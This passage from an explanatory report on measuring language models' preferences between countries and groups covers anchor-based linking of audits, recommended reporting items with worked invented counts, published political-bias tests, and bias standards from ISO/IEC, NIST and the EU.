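Now suppose audit 2 embedded its questions in a news article, which lowered Kenya's strength by 0.9 relative to every other country. After the auditor resets the average to zero, the anchor differences are 0.22 for Japan, 0.17 for Brazil and 1.17 for Kenya. Their mean, 0.52, puts Norway at 1.40, which is 0.30 too high because averaging the three anchors adds a third of Kenya's shift to every linked score. The median difference, 0.22, puts Norway at 1.10 again. Auditors should publish the difference for each anchor and decide beforehand whether to use the median or to drop an anchor that moves too far.

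Comparing the anchors with each other can't reveal a shift that they all share. If the news article had lowered the scores for Japan, Brazil and Kenya equally, the differences between those scores would stay the same, but the linked scores for Norway and Portugal would both be wrong. The best protection is to choose anchors that vary in region, wealth and popularity.

The assumption often fails when the setting changes. In the study by Trhlik and colleagues, a country's rank on a given question differed significantly between at least two settings in 76.7% of cases, and in 51.3% even on the objective questions. An auditor therefore can't safely use anchors to link a news-article audit with a bare question. Shared countries also don't make two audits comparable if the questions differ. Seven of the eleven countries in the GPT-4o exchange rates also appear in the 15-country list, but one audit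 asked about saving lives and the other about matters such as vibes and democracy.

Two audits can also stretch the scale differently. If a model samples its answer directly from its scores for "A" and "B", halving the temperature doubles every Bradley-Terry strength. The auditor then needs two constants:

s₁ = a × s₂ + b

Here s₁ and s₂ are a country's strengths on the two scales, a is the anchors' standard deviation in audit 1 divided by that in audit 2, and b makes the anchors' averages match. If every strength in the original audit 2 doubled, a would be about 0.48 and b about 0.38, and Norway's 1.40 would become 1.05 on audit 1's scale. Three anchors are too few to estimate the scaling factor a reliably, and ten would be more sensible.

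Linking scores through shared anchors is much riskier between different models, because how each model treats the anchors is part of what the audit is trying to measure. A LessWrong post by Tim fitted Bradley-Terry strengths to models' choices between values. "Dramatic craft" scored higher than "narrative restraint" by 1.73 in GPT-4.1-mini and by 7.10 in Grok-4. Rescaling the models to make these gaps equal might erase a real difference in how strongly they prefer one value to the other. The fitted strengths also predicted held-out choices much better for Grok-4 (88.1%) than for o4-mini (62.4%), where chance is 50%. There is little point in linking scores that barely predict a model's own choices. To compare two models, an auditor should ask both about the same pairs in the same words and compare how often each picks each option.

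### A minimum report

Readers can link two audits only if the auditors publish more than their scores. The following items would let a reader link them, or work out why they can't be linked.

| What to publish | What the reader can do with it |
|---|---|
| Every group, in the exact words of the prompt, and the source of the list | Judge which claims the list supports and find possible anchors |
| The count for each option in every pair, separately for each order | Change the baseline, remove a group or refit the scores |
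| Refusals, ties and unreadable replies, counted separately for every pair | Check whether the conclusion depends on how the auditor treated them |
| The exact prompts, including the system prompt, and the instructions for any model that grades the answers | Rerun the audit |
| The dated model version, temperature, reasoning setting and dates of the run | Tell a change in the model from a change in the test |
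| The main baseline and at least one alternative | See at once whether the conclusion depends on the baseline |

A matched-case audit needs to report the decision on every case under every label instead of the pair counts. It also needs to identify the model by more than its commercial name, because the version behind a name can change. In its documentation for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI warns that its figures for older models come from the latest versions of those models and may differ from the figures published at launch.

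The pair counts are the most useful item. Suppose an auditor asks a model 200 times about each pair of four countries and reports that it slightly favours Americans. These are the invented counts, with both orders combined to save space:

| Pair | First country chosen | Second country chosen | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, France | 90 | 100 | 10 |
| United States, Brazil | 80 | 110 | 10 |
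| United States, Kenya | 120 | 60 | 20 |
| France, Brazil | 98 | 98 | 4 |
| France, Kenya | 130 | 60 | 10 |
| Brazil, Kenya | 126 | 64 | 10 |

A reader can recalculate the American result in several ways without asking the model anything.

| Baseline and treatment of refusals | Share of choices for the United States |
|---|---|
| Average of the other three, refusals dropped | 52.0% |
| Average of France and Brazil, refusals dropped | 44.7% |
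| Kenya, refusals dropped | 66.7% |
| Average of the other three, refusals counted against the United States | 48.3% |
| Average of the other three, refusals counted for the United States | 55.0% |

The favourable headline depends on including Kenya, and it doesn't survive if the reader counts the refusals against the United States.

Results against France alone don't establish how the model would choose between other pairs of countries. Approval rates can be subtracted to compare any two countries, but choices between pairs needn't follow any such rule. The model splits evenly between France and Brazil, so Luce's rule predicts that it would pick the United States over each of them 47% of the time. It actually picked the United States over Brazil only 42% of the time.

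For eleven countries, a complete file with two orders and three counts for each pair would contain only 330 numbers.

### What auditors and laboratories release

Some recent audits come close to this standard. The Center for AI Safety publishes its results for each pair, its full lists, its exact prompts and the model's stated reasons. However, its method page lists models such as "GPT-5.5" without dated versions, which makes later reruns harder to interpret. Trhlik and colleagues released their data with the models' reasoning, the fitted utilities and the code, so another team can run the same test on a new model.

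AI laboratories mostly publish tests of political bias. In Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), six models each answered 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The two requests in each pair came from opposing political sides, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the model had helped both sides equally well. Even-handedness scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4 Maverick. Anthropic published the requests and the grading instructions.

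The gap between the Claude models and GPT-5 is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic ran its own models with their system prompt and GPT-5 without one, and it acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably change the results. Results also depend on the grader. As graders, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed on 92% of pairs, but Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a larger disagreement over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply was polite but didn't do what the user had asked.

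OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) used about 500 questions, with five versions for each of 100 topics, ranging from "liberal charged" to "conservative charged". GPT-5 graded the replies from 0 to 1, with lower scores being better, for five faults, such as giving a personal political opinion or covering only one side. OpenAI found that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than its earlier ones. It published sample questions and a simplified version of the grading instructions.

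Researchers can't convert GPT-5's 89% on Anthropic's test into a score on OpenAI's. GPT-5 is the only model family in both tests, which isn't enough to work out how the two scales relate, and the tests used different settings. If OpenAI released all its questions and instructions, other researchers could run the same six models through both tests and see whether the rankings agree. Anthropic writes that there is "no consensus" on how to measure political bias and calls for a shared standard.

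Neither test measures how a model treats people of different nationalities, races or sexes. A June 2026 system card from Anthropic also covers the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, a test of social stereotypes. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 includes only one bias evaluation, which concerns fairness towards the user. Neither lab appears to publish a table showing how its models choose between every pair of groups.

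### What official standards require

ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), the main international document on the subject, states that before testing, an auditor "can" specify the relevant groups, the fairness metric and the largest acceptable difference (delta). This step is optional, because ISO documents use "can" for possibilities and "shall" for requirements.

One of its metrics, demographic parity, requires

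P(Ŷ = ŷ | A = m) = P(Ŷ = ŷ | A = n) for all groups m and n

where Ŷ is the system's decision and A is the person's group. This compares every group with every other, so it needs no baseline. But ISO/IEC leave the choice of groups and delta to the auditor. One auditor could compare two races with a delta of five points, another could compare seven with a delta of three, and they could reach opposite verdicts on the same model while both following the document.

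Standards can be more specific when the task is narrower. Biometric Update reports that ISO/IEC 19795-10 defines specific measures of how biometric systems' performance varies across demographic groups. These measures were probably easier to agree on because a face or fingerprint match is either right or wrong, whereas a choice between two nationalities has no correct answer.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has concentrated on evaluation in general. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 draft, gives voluntary advice on setting objectives, running tests and reporting results. A final version doesn't appear to be out. In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), eighteen organisations objected that the draft lacks guidance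 on civil rights. The alliance wrote the letter after testing models that recommend homes to buyers. The organisations asked NIST to add tests for disparate treatment and disparate impact, and to require results for each legally protected group. This would help readers a great deal, but they didn't ask for pairwise counts or a second baseline. A July 2026 guide from an international network of government AI institutes, NAAIMES (2026), excludes designing new evaluations and interpreting results, the two stages where the comparison set matters most.

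In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, but the order set no metric for neutrality. Fortune (2025) linked Anthropic's publication of its test to the administration's campaign against "woke AI".

The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their training and test data for possible bias. *Standardised bias?* explains that the act leaves much of the technical detail to European standards bodies. The European Commission requested a standard on bias to support these rules, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*, and a draft appeared in November 2026. The summary in DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026) includes bias that the provider and the deployer don't want "according to their specification of the AI system".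 If the final text keeps this approach, two companies could specify different unwanted biases and produce results that can't be compared. Equinet's *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (2025), a guide for Europe's equality bodies, lists unclear thresholds among the remaining problems.

### Should every audit use the same groups?

Many disagreements in this field come from auditors using different lists of groups. A fixed list would make linking almost unnecessary, stop auditors from choosing groups after seeing the answers, and let readers follow a model's results from one version to the next.

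The most practical objection is that the relevant groups differ between countries. NFHA asks for results by race, colour, national origin, religion, sex, familial status and disability, a list that follows American housing law. An audit in India would also need to include caste. A single list that satisfied every country would be very long, and chance alone would produce large gaps between its highest and lowest groups. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) proposes a flexible method for building assessments around each organisation's needs. This suits a hospital checking one product, but it gives readers no way to compare results from two hospitals.

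If every audit asked about the same eleven countries, a developer could also train a model to answer "no preference" for those 55 pairs without changing its preferences about other countries. NFHA warns that evaluation frameworks often become targets for optimisation, and that a model may do well only because a benchmark leaves out the discrimination it produces. Even without such training, a test can become less useful when scores approach the maximum. Anthropic reports 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on its political test, which leaves little room to distinguish better models.

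The least visible risk of a standard is that people come to treat its baseline as normal. OpenAI took many of its topics from the platforms of the major US parties, and its "neutral" version of each question sits between American liberals and conservatives. Anthropic also focused on US politics and gave every topic equal weight. A model that scored perfectly on both tests could still seem partisan in a country where the main parties disagree about other things, or where both stand to one side of the American centre. Similarly, if every hiring audit reported its results relative to White men, people would come to treat White men as the norm.

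These objections are convincing against a complete fixed list, but much less so against a small shared part.

### A common core, local additions and a hidden part

In a shared design, every auditor would ask about the same core of perhaps eight countries, chosen to vary in region, wealth and popularity, with the same wording and settings. With ten answers in each order, the core's 28 pairs take 560 calls. An auditor who adds five countries of local interest, and compares each with all the others, needs another 1,000 calls. The core countries then serve as common reference points for the additions. The standard would require auditors to report the pair counts but let them choose the baseline that fits their claim.

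A developer could still train a model to treat the core countries as equal. The countries' scores would then bunch together, and auditors could no longer use them to tell whether two audits had stretched the scale differently. An independent body could reduce this risk by keeping a second set of countries and wordings secret. It should draw the public and secret sets at random from the same source, so that a difference in results is unlikely to come from their content. A model that answered "no preference" in 98% of the public pairs and 60% of the secret ones would probably have been trained on the public pairs.

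NIST's statistical report AI 800-3 distinguishes a model's score on a fixed set of questions from its expected score on the wider population of questions that set represents. Similarly, an audit's public core, with its fixed countries and prompts, measures only how the model treats those countries in those words. Claims about countries in general need a random sample, such as the audit's hidden one.

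NIST's AI Technology Evaluation already tests models on data they haven't seen and scores them all with common metrics (Defense One, 2026). The programme is voluntary and begins with image tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety. Audits of group preferences could follow the same procedure, though the programme doesn't cover that subject yet.

Keeping the hidden part secret would be harder for closed models, because the auditor has to send the questions to the developer's servers. The independent body would need the developer to agree not to store them, or would have to treat each hidden question as public after using it. It could replace part of the set every year and keep the rest as anchors to link each year's results to the last.
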